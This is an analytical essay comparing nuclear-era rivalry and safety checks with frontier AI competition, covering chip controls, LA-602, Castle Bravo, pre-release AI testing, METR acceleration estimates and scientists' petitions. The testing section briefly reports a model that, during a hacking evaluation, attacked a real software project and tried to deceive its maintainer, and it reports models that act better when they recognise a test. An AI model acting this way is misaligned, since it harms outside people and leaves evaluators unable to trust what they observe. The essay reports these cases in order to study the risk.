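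The gigafactories would also run on foreign chips. *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (Ceccarelli, 2026) puts Europe's dependence on outside suppliers of AI hardware at about 100%, and the European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies. A gigafactory would protect European users if an American cloud company cut them off, but not if the US government stopped chip exports. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the November rule can apply even to chips that a foreign data centre already owns. American officials would therefore have a say in which customers a European site could serve.

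South Korea is spending less and has produced a model. Its government began with five teams competing to develop a national model and had cut them to three by August 2026 (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The vice-minister for science, Ryu Je-myung, gave a motive similar to Britain's and France's. He said that countries were starting to impose export controls in their own interest, so national security and economic sovereignty required a strong Korean model (OhmyNews, *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*). The same article reports that the best Korean model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 16 points behind the leader, placing South Korea third after the United States and China.

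Officials took independence seriously enough to drop the internet company Naver from the contest because it had used some weights from Alibaba's Qwen, according to Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project*. South Korea still depends on foreign hardware, since the government supports the remaining teams with about 1,000 Nvidia chips. But it reached third place with a hundredth of the chips planned for one European gigafactory, so a country can come fairly close to the frontier in AI for a sum that would have bought nothing useful in the nuclear race.

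### Uranium and chips as points of control

Hatz found that scholars who draw on nuclear history often treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material. In one way, chips are easier to control than uranium was. Low-grade uranium ore lies under many countries, and Stalin could find more by sending out geologists. The best AI chips come from a handful of factories, and building a new factory takes years and requires equipment that the United States and its allies also restrict.

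Chips are harder to trace, though. They are small, valuable and identical to the chips in thousands of lawful data centres. A customer can also use them from another continent, whereas a bomb maker needs physical possession of the uranium. The November rule is meant to address this by making data centres check who owns their customers, so it depends on companies all over the world being honest and diligent.

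Advanced chips are also easier to replace. A bomb programme had no good substitute for uranium, only poorer ore at a higher price. An AI developer can use a larger number of weaker chips, or better algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a two- to sixfold yearly saving in computing power from better algorithms. At that rate, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power but equally good algorithms would reach the same result 1.3 to 3.3 years later. Chinese developers have usually been only months behind, which suggests that their effective shortage was smaller or that distillation and their own ideas made up for much of it.

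Once the Soviet Union had its first few hundred tons of uranium, the Trust's purchases could no longer prevent a Soviet bomb. A country with smuggled or stockpiled chips, by contrast, soon needs more, because chips go out of date and the computing needed for a frontier model grows every year. Chip controls can therefore keep a rival behind for as long as it lacks good chips of its own, but they cannot permanently deny it any particular level of ability.

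### Buying time or hardening the race

Supporters of controls argue that even a temporary delay is valuable. The leading country can use the time to make the technology safer or to negotiate, and its rival may change its policy or its government. Opponents reply that refusing to supply a country convinces it that it needs its own source. It then works harder to develop one, and the supplier loses the influence it had while the country depended on it.

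The cases support the first argument on delay. A shortage of ore probably delayed the Soviet Union by some months and perhaps a year, the loss of Soviet experts delayed the Lanzhou plant, and Moonshot expects to lose at least six months per release in the worst case. The cases only partly support the second argument. Britain, China and the Chinese chip industry had all begun their programmes before anyone cut them off, so refusal did not create those programmes. But it removed the cheaper choice of relying on someone else and made the programmes harder for their own governments to cancel.

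The loss of influence is easier to see. After 1960 the Soviet Union could no longer pressure China by threatening to withdraw help, because it had already withdrawn it. In 1963 Britain, which had American help again, joined the United States and the Soviet Union in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but China and France refused to sign. Resentment was not the only reason, since both countries still needed such tests to catch up.

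Some proposals would offer access in return for restraint. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Countries that joined Chips for Peace would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and limit outsiders' access to chips. The United States already runs Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains whose members include Japan and Qatar, according to the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*. An arrangement like this might satisfy South Korea or the European Union. It would do less to restrain China unless China could join, and American chips will be worth less to China once Huawei's are good enough.

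## What was checked before going ahead

A lead over a rival makes a technology safer only if its builders use the extra time to look for dangers. They can miss a danger because they are in a hurry, because the necessary science does not exist yet, or because they would rather not look. Rivalry causes haste, but it explains less about the worst oversights of the nuclear age. Well before they exploded a bomb, Manhattan Project scientists worked out that it would not ignite the atmosphere. The makers of the hydrogen bomb later misjudged how its fuel would behave, and the superpowers built tens of thousands of weapons before anyone studied what smoke from burning cities would do to the climate. AI developers test their models before release, but they have no theory that predicts how a model will behave, and there are signs that competition is reducing the time for testing.

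### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer led a small group of physicists studying whether a fission bomb could set off a hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller noticed that the heat might also fuse nitrogen in the air and that the reaction might spread around the world. Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. In a recollection that Ord quotes, Compton thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. He told an interviewer in 1982 that he had never believed in the danger and would not have bothered with the trip, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

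Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because of their positive charges, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which requires an enormous temperature. Each fusion releases energy that can heat the surrounding air. But hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and most of that radiation escapes. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it.

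Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946. For each temperature, they divided the energy lost by the energy gained and called the result the safety factor. If it fell below 1, the fire would spread. The lowest value they found was about 1.6, according to a passage quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*. It occurred at a temperature of about 10 million electronvolts, or 116 billion degrees.

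The three physicists got a safety factor as low as 1.6 because they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They treated every collision in which two nuclei touched as a fusion, and they assumed that all the energy stayed where it was released. When experimenters had fired neutrons at nitrogen, at most about one in sixteen such collisions had produced a reaction. If nitrogen nuclei fused with each other equally rarely, the safety factor would be about 26.

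No planned bomb could have produced such heat. According to the abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the bomb would have needed a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, equal to a cube ten metres on each side. In a fireball that large, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would make a chain reaction impossible.

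When LA-602 was written, nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse with each other, and the physicists could not exclude some more complicated way for the reaction to spread. They warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide, and recommended further work. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory confirmed the report's main conclusion. They found that even the oceans could ignite only if they held twenty times as much deuterium as they do and the bomb yielded 20 million megatons.

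The report came thirteen months after the first test, so it summarized earlier reasoning and was not the check that cleared the bomb for testing. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test because the scientists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

In an interview published in 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis in LA-602 for deriving a probability. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large. The figure is better evidence of how much risk Compton was willing to accept than of how likely a catastrophe was. A three-in-a-million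 chance of killing all of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting later generations.

The physicists had three years between Teller's worry and the test, so rivalry did not rush this calculation, but it did limit who could check their work. Ord points out that wartime secrecy ruled out any outside review, and that the scientists had reasons to want a reassuring answer because the bomb would help their country. He suggests that a second group of atomic scientists could have analysed the problem separately, and that a "red team" could have looked for the strongest arguments against going ahead. Both groups could have worked inside the project, so secrecy did not prevent either check.

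The Germans worried about a similar accident, a fission reaction that would not stop. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg whether scientists could control fission with absolute certainty and got no final answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was plainly not delighted by the idea of the earth turning into a glowing star. If the danger had been real, a German test would have killed Americans too, so each side had an interest in its enemy getting the physics right.

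### Trinity and Potsdam

The date of the first test, code-named Trinity, shows the effect of a deadline more clearly. Truman had put off his July 1945 conference with Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, near Berlin, so that he would know by then whether the bomb worked. Groves wanted the test done before the talks began. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the pressure to finish in time had been incredible. Rain and lightning delayed the test by an hour and a half, and the bomb exploded on the morning of 16 July, the day before the conference opened.

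The physicists had already settled the question of atmospheric ignition, so the hurry did not affect it. But the hurry left little time to wait for good weather, and the weather determined where the fallout would land. Shortly before the test, two Los Alamos scientists calculated that dangerous amounts could reach inhabited areas. Soldiers stood ready to evacuate nearby ranches, but nobody warned the residents, and the soldiers never evacuated them, even though instruments measured high radiation in some inhabited areas.

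Germany, the original rival, had surrendered in May and had nothing to do with this deadline. Rivalry with the Soviet Union was one cause of the haste, because Truman wanted to know how strong his position was before he dealt with Stalin. He also wanted to end the war with Japan. Secrecy explains the decision not to warn the residents better than haste does, since the army could have moved people out in advance without delaying anything.

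### The lithium mistake

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos had expected a yield of about 6 megatons, or 5 by Ord's account. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The bomb's fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus breaks into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The tritium then fuses with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. Lithium-6 is rare in nature, so engineers had enriched the lithium to about 40% lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to absorb neutrons and contribute almost nothing during the explosion.

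They had overlooked what happens when the neutron is fast enough:

*lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium-4 + tritium + slower neutron*

Splitting lithium-7 absorbs about 2.5 million electronvolts, but the tritium it produces releases 17.6 million when it fuses with deuterium. The original neutron also survives and can then split lithium-6. According to Ord, the supposedly inert lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The extra fusion produced more fast neutrons, which split uranium in the bomb's casing, and that fission created most of the fallout.

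Radioactive ash fell on more than 200 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen on nearby atolls, and the navy took at least two days to evacuate all the islanders. Many of the children from Rongelap, the worst-hit inhabited atoll, later developed thyroid tumours. The ash also fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and its radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

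Physicists could have avoided the lithium error by firing fast neutrons at lithium-7 in a laboratory. They had no obvious shortage of time, and Ord notes that they had worked on this calculation for much longer than on the ignition problem. They did not question an assumption that seemed safe. In the hours before the shot, forecasters reported that winds at some heights were turning towards inhabited islands. Haste, or at least impatience, better explains the commanders' decision to go ahead anyway. Competition with the Soviet Union was the reason for the whole test series, but it does not explain why nobody had measured the lithium reaction.

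Ord uses Bravo to cast doubt on the earlier reassurance about the atmosphere. If scientists of the same calibre could make a serious error in a similar calculation, he argues, nobody could be sure that the chance of such an error in 1942 was below 1%. The chance of disaster then has two parts:

*P*(disaster) = *P*(calculation right) × *P*(disaster if right) + *P*(calculation wrong) × *P*(disaster if wrong)

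Suppose the calculation rules out disaster if it is right, but has a 1% chance of being wrong, in which case the probability of disaster is one in a thousand. The total risk is then one in 100,000, more than three times what Compton was supposedly willing to accept, and all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

The Bravo designers wanted their best estimate of the yield, so overlooking a reaction made their answer wrong. Konopinski and his colleagues, however, wanted an upper limit on the danger and had already assumed that nitrogen fused as readily as its size allowed. An overlooked reaction between nitrogen nuclei could hardly have pushed the danger above that limit. Bravo is therefore a good argument for having a second team check the work, but weaker evidence that Konopinski's team had been lucky.

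### The smoke nobody studied

Early on, Los Alamos considered some of the effects of a large nuclear war. Reines (1947), in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earths Atmosphere*, estimated how much radioactivity many explosions would spread around the globe. He thought the true figure was probably between a twentieth of his estimate and twenty times it. He also suggested that a meteorologist study how air mixes between the northern and southern hemispheres.

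Scientists did not publish an analysis of the smoke for another 35 years. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that fires after a nuclear war could darken the sky for weeks. The next year a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated the resulting fall in temperature and called it nuclear winter. Soot from burning cities would rise above the rain clouds that normally wash it out, block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the war. Ord thinks this could lead to human extinction, though he stresses that nobody knows how severe or prolonged the cooling would be.

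By the time scientists studied how smoke from burning cities could affect the climate, the two superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads. Much of the delay occurred because climate models and the computers to run them were primitive when the build-up began. But the first step required only an estimate of how much would burn and how much smoke it would make, and the Hiroshima firestorm of 1945 had already shown that a nuclear attack could set a city on fire. The US National Academy of Sciences studied the worldwide effects of nuclear war in 1975 and considered dust and damage to the ozone layer, but not smoke from cities. American war planners based their damage estimates on blast and left out most fire damage because they thought it was too unpredictable.

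Rivalry probably influenced which questions the planners asked. A planner who must ensure that a bomb destroys a Soviet factory needs to know about blast, and has little reason to ask about harvests in India. But no deadline forced anyone to skip that question, and governments could have paid for the research during the long quiet periods of the Cold War.

### What developers test before release

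A company preparing to release a frontier model usually tests whether the model can help someone make a weapon, break into computers or work alone for long periods. Testers also try to bypass the model's safeguards and look for signs that it deceives its users. Outside groups do some of this work. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and asked the company to fill in an "assurance checklist", because test results alone can mislead. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) states that the answers increased its confidence in the results, but that the method would need considerable work to keep up with more capable models.

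Bomb designers could use the known forces between nuclei to calculate what would happen in conditions that nobody had ever produced. AI developers know every number inside a network, but they have no theory for predicting what the model will do from those billions of numbers, so they have to run it and watch.

A test can only sample a model's behaviour. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and testers see no failures in *n* independent trials. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At a million uses, that would still allow up to 3,000 failures a day if those uses all occurred in one day. The limit also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model does not behave better when it recognises a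 test. LA-602 did not have this last problem, because nitrogen reacts the same way whether or not it is being tested.

Automatic scoring is another source of error. METR had an AI agent attempt some real software tasks and found that its code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review.

The clearest evidence of haste is an April 2025 report in the *Financial Times*. People familiar with OpenAI's work told the newspaper that staff and outside groups were getting only days to test its newest models, when they had once had months, and they blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. That may well be true of tests a computer can score, but automation does not help much in finding dangers nobody has written a test for. The same month, OpenAI revised its safety policy to allow itself to adjust its requirements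 if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, which is the trade-off in Armstrong's model.

Testing can itself do damage. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model, which had internet access, attacked a real software project and tried to deceive the person who maintained it. As with Castle Bravo, the test's effects went beyond what its organisers had planned for, but the institute reported that no harm resulted.

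The institute does not sell models and was not trying to beat a competitor, so rivalry is an unlikely direct cause. The main causes were that nobody could calculate beforehand what the model would do, and that the test set-up left real targets within its reach. When the institute repeated the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less but also remarked more often that they were being tested, which makes their better behaviour harder to interpret.

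### How fast the models are improving

Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the faster AI helps to build its successors, the less time developers have to check each model before relying on it. In the autumn of 2026, several groups tried to measure how fast this was happening. METR studied Anthropic from inside the company, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of public models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own agents, and Google DeepMind published a report in October on its own progress.

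| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Growth in scores on Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Length of task, in skilled human time, that models complete half the time | Up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months |
| OpenAI | Agents' success on research tasks that take people two to four hours | 46% in October, up from 23% in March |
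| Google DeepMind | Growth in scores on its own index | No significant speed-up |

METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it considered this figure very uncertain, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae, METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

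This range matters because Anthropic has tied safety measures to a threshold. Rodriguez explains that the company plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring its internal development closely, by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it did not believe it had reached that point. METR's best estimate for October is almost exactly at the threshold, but its range extends well to either side. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's rule depends on measuring a doubling, so it does not work well when the measurement could be off by half.

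Some of the evidence companies have used is weaker still. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. In October, employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight.

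Even if the employees are right about their own tasks, Anthropic could be progressing only twice as fast. If AI speeds up half of the work twelvefold and the other half not at all, all of it together takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time, which is only 1.8 times as fast. METR used to measure how much AI speeds up work by having developers do some tasks with AI and others without. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses new data from these experiments, which had become unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

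Tests of the models are also reaching their limits. Understanding AI reported in April 2026 that one model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. Long tasks are expensive to create, and few people have time to do them for comparison. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

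Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically scored tests favour tidy problems and make AI look more capable than it is at real work. OpenAI's figures support his view of AI's ability. Its agents finished fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, while METR's best result was 27 hours. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing code for running models. But the figures do not show slow improvement, since in October the agents succeeded at 35% of tasks that take people four to eight hours, a higher rate than they managed in March on tasks half as long.

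Google DeepMind's evidence is harder to interpret. The company found in its October report that its capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed one new model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

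Both statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder for human researchers to find, AI could supply a growing share of the progress while the total rate stays the same. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind, or have been promoting his products. Each company uses its own index and decides what to publish, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic is speeding up more than Google or just measuring differently.

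Forecasters did not predict Anthropic's speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. They missed it partly because nobody has a tested theory of how AI research speeds up when AI does more of it, and partly because rivalry leads the companies to keep their unreleased models and much of the evidence about them to themselves. Including unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9.

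The time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. It grew fastest after a July incident, separate from the British one, that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As with Bravo and the *Lucky Dragon*, an accident brought the subject more attention.

The physicists of 1942 could rely on an early answer to whether a bomb could ignite the air, because the question stayed the same for the three years before the Trinity test. AI developers lack this advantage because their models keep changing. If the length of task that AI models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a thousandfold in three years. A safety test of today's model will reveal little about its replacement, so developers have to repeat the work for each new model, and competition gives them a reason to cut it short every time.

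## What the builders thought: petitions, polls and surveys

Some Manhattan Project scientists had doubts about using the atomic bomb. In the summer of 1945 they produced a report, a poll and a petition, but none of these changed what the United States did to Japan. A year later many of the same scientists helped persuade Congress to take control of atomic energy away from the army. AI researchers' warnings have reached far larger audiences, but what people write or sign doesn't reliably predict what they will do.

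### The Franck Report

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Truman on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton briefed his Chicago laboratory the next day, which set off a flurry of activity, according to Fehner and Gosling. Seven scientists there, including Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, formed a committee under the physicist James Franck and finished a reply on 11 June.

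*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would set off an arms race and spoil the chance of an agreement to prevent one. Other countries would hardly trust a government that had secretly built the bomb, suddenly used it and then proposed to abolish it. The report suggested first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it on Japan later if the United Nations and the American public approved.

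The committee also argued that if international control seemed hopeless, the United States should put off even the demonstration, because the race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after" it. Until then, other countries would have to work without knowing that a bomb could be made to explode. The committee admitted that money for the work might dry up during the delay and that continued secrecy would make other governments more suspicious. Its advice therefore depended on whether Stalin would accept controls, which physicists were no better able to judge than anyone else.

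The Franck Report's technical forecasts held up well. It predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. The report also considered it very unlikely that the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the world's land, had no large uranium deposits, a point that American intelligence analysts later missed.

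Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The Interim Committee's scientific advisers, who included Compton and Oppenheimer, could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (quoted in JF Ptak Science Books, 2008). On 21 June the committee confirmed its decision. The public could not read the report until 1946, after censors had altered it. They had inked out a whole sentence in the original, just after the explanation that the bomb had been built so fast for fear of Germany.

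### One poll, two majorities

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who directed the Chicago laboratory, to find out what the other scientists there thought. Each voter read five options and put the number of the closest one in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
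| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

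The first three options all allowed full use against Japan eventually, and 87% of voters chose one of them. But options 2, 3 and 4 all included a demonstration, and 83% chose one of those. Both sides could claim a large majority, and Gizmodo notes that people read the result in whichever way suited them.

The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest. It could mean exploding a bomb over an empty bay or over a naval base full of people. Someone who took it in the second sense could argue that Hiroshima was the demonstration and that Japan then had three days to surrender before Nagasaki. Many of the 69 people who voted for this option would probably have been appalled by that reading, but the ballot had no question about it.

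About 250 scientists received the question and 60% answered, a decent sample for a secret wartime poll. But Daniels left out the laboratory's Argonne site and its patent division, and the poll did not cover Los Alamos, where people were still working on the weapon. The Chicago scientists had finished most of their share of the work and had more time to think about the consequences.

The voters also knew less than the officials did. The ballot didn't include the option to soften the surrender terms or wait for the Soviet Union to enter the war against Japan, and no one had yet exploded an atomic bomb. The vote most likely took place on Thursday 12 July. Daniels dated it to Thursday 18 July, but the 18th was a Wednesday, and JF Ptak Science Books places the poll before the Trinity test on 16 July.

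### Szilard's petition

Szilard was meanwhile collecting signatures for a petition asking Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities involved. Seventy Chicago scientists signed the final version, dated 17 July. The petition also had supporters at Oak Ridge, including the biologist Howard Gest, who signed it there. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest recalls that scientists at both sites had been meeting to discuss the political implications of atomic energy.

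Szilard could not publish the petition without breaking the secrecy laws, so he sent it through official channels, which were run by the people he was trying to overrule. Compton passed it to the army on 24 July. Groves kept it until 1 August, then sent it to the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, where it was filed. Truman was abroad at the Potsdam conference and probably never saw it. The order to bomb Japan had gone out on 25 July, a week before the petition reached Stimson's office.

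### Civilian control

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have allowed serving officers to run atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations, went to Washington and lobbied senators and journalists. The bill stalled, and Congress instead passed one introduced by Senator Brien McMahon. On 1 January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilians, took over the atomic program from the army.

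The scientists had allies, including politicians who disliked military control for their own reasons. But the scientists also had much more influence than in June 1945, when a few officials were deciding in secret and the bombs were nearly ready. Now the scientists were famous, and Congress was debating an open question.

Their victory put a civilian commission in charge of the bombs but did not slow the build-up, and the commission went on to make thousands of them. The McMahon Act also gave scientists an official advisory committee, which Truman overruled on the hydrogen bomb three years later.

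### What AI researchers tell surveys

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace, who also studied Szilard's secrecy campaign, led a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of those invited took part. Her team asked randomly chosen groups slightly different questions, which shows how wording affected the answers.

One group of researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Naming a cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine. Wording affected the forecasts of progress even more. Researchers gave machines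 a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116.

The 5% and 10% figures are therefore not measurements of risk, but it is still informative that so few respondents put the risk at zero. Respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. About 35% thought slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, 27% preferred the current speed and 38% wanted faster progress.

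These answers predate reasoning models and the agents that now do much of the leading companies' programming. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a smaller survey, with 475 responses, in which 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety and control mechanisms existed. Most respondents worked at universities and may see the matter differently from staff at frontier companies who work with unreleased models every day.

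The evidence from inside the AI companies is more recent but less systematic. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, reports widespread concern among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI that internal models are improving so fast that it may not be safe to release them or to train stronger ones. Nobody has published a count of how many employees share this concern, and those who do have more reason to talk to reporters. A confidential ballot like Daniels's would be more useful, and any of these companies could easily hold one.

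### What the public wants

Before the events of 2026, the American public was more worried about AI than the experts were. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 51% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15% of AI experts. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 adults and found that 64% wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it was proven safe or never built. It is hard to object to requiring proof of safety, and agreeing with the requirement does not show how much economic growth, or how much of a lead over China, a voter would give up for it.

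Public attention jumped in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, though that figure measures interest rather than agreement.

A poll on one question can easily mislead about another. Franck's committee cited surveys in which Americans opposed using poison gas on Japan even if it would shorten the war, and suggested that they might not support the atomic bomb either. But when Gallup asked in August 1945, after Japan had offered to surrender, 85% approved of the bombings. By then, people were judging a weapon that had been used and seemed to have ended the war.

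### From the pause letter to the MisAnthropic Statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Fortune, 2023). Two months later he and Dario Amodei signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

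The pause letter asked companies to do something specific by a certain date, and no leading company did it. Executives could sign the statement without changing what their companies did, because it made no specific request. Musk launched xAI in the same year he signed the pause letter, which is a reason not to read too much into signatures.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic, one of the center's earlier signers, of warning about self-improving AI while racing "to build it first". The signers add that the company has weakened its safety pledges, lobbied for rules that suit it and used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

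The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 signers at the petition's launch. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, put the number at about 430 the following evening, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, claimed more than 1,000 by 24 November. The first signers include Nobel laureates, mathematicians, philosophers and novelists, but nobody who lists a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The petition is therefore much weaker evidence of what builders think than the Chicago poll.

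The signers also want different things. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) points out that Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, fears that Anthropic will impose safety rules on everyone else. Nate Soares, who also signed, expects superintelligence to kill everyone whichever company builds it. Both could sign because the wording was vague. Others agreed at least in part but did not sign. The researcher Nathan Lambert shared some of the criticism but found the text too strong, and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, reported that several safety groups agreed privately but feared losing funding. He did not name the groups, so outsiders cannot check this.

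The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is accurate but incomplete. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that in February Anthropic dropped a promise that, whatever its competitors did, it would not go ahead without certain safeguards. It now promises to consider a delay if it is in the lead and thinks continuing would materially raise the risk of catastrophe. The company argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. The evidence for the lobbying charge is more mixed, because Anthropic asked for changes to one Californian safety bill but publicly supported a later one.

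Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. A spokesperson later answered its critics in general terms in Nolan (2026), *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, saying that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision, but the reply did not address the February change. The share sale went ahead despite the signers' statement and raised more than $81 billion, the most in history. The shares fell below their offer price within a week, but there is no evidence that the signers caused the fall, and they had not asked investors to do anything specific.

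### Orders, shares and the power to leave

The Chicago scientists had little to bargain with in July 1945. They had already delivered what the army needed from them, and military secrecy barred them from telling the public about their work. A scientist could resign, as Joseph Rotblat had from Los Alamos, but had to do so quietly.

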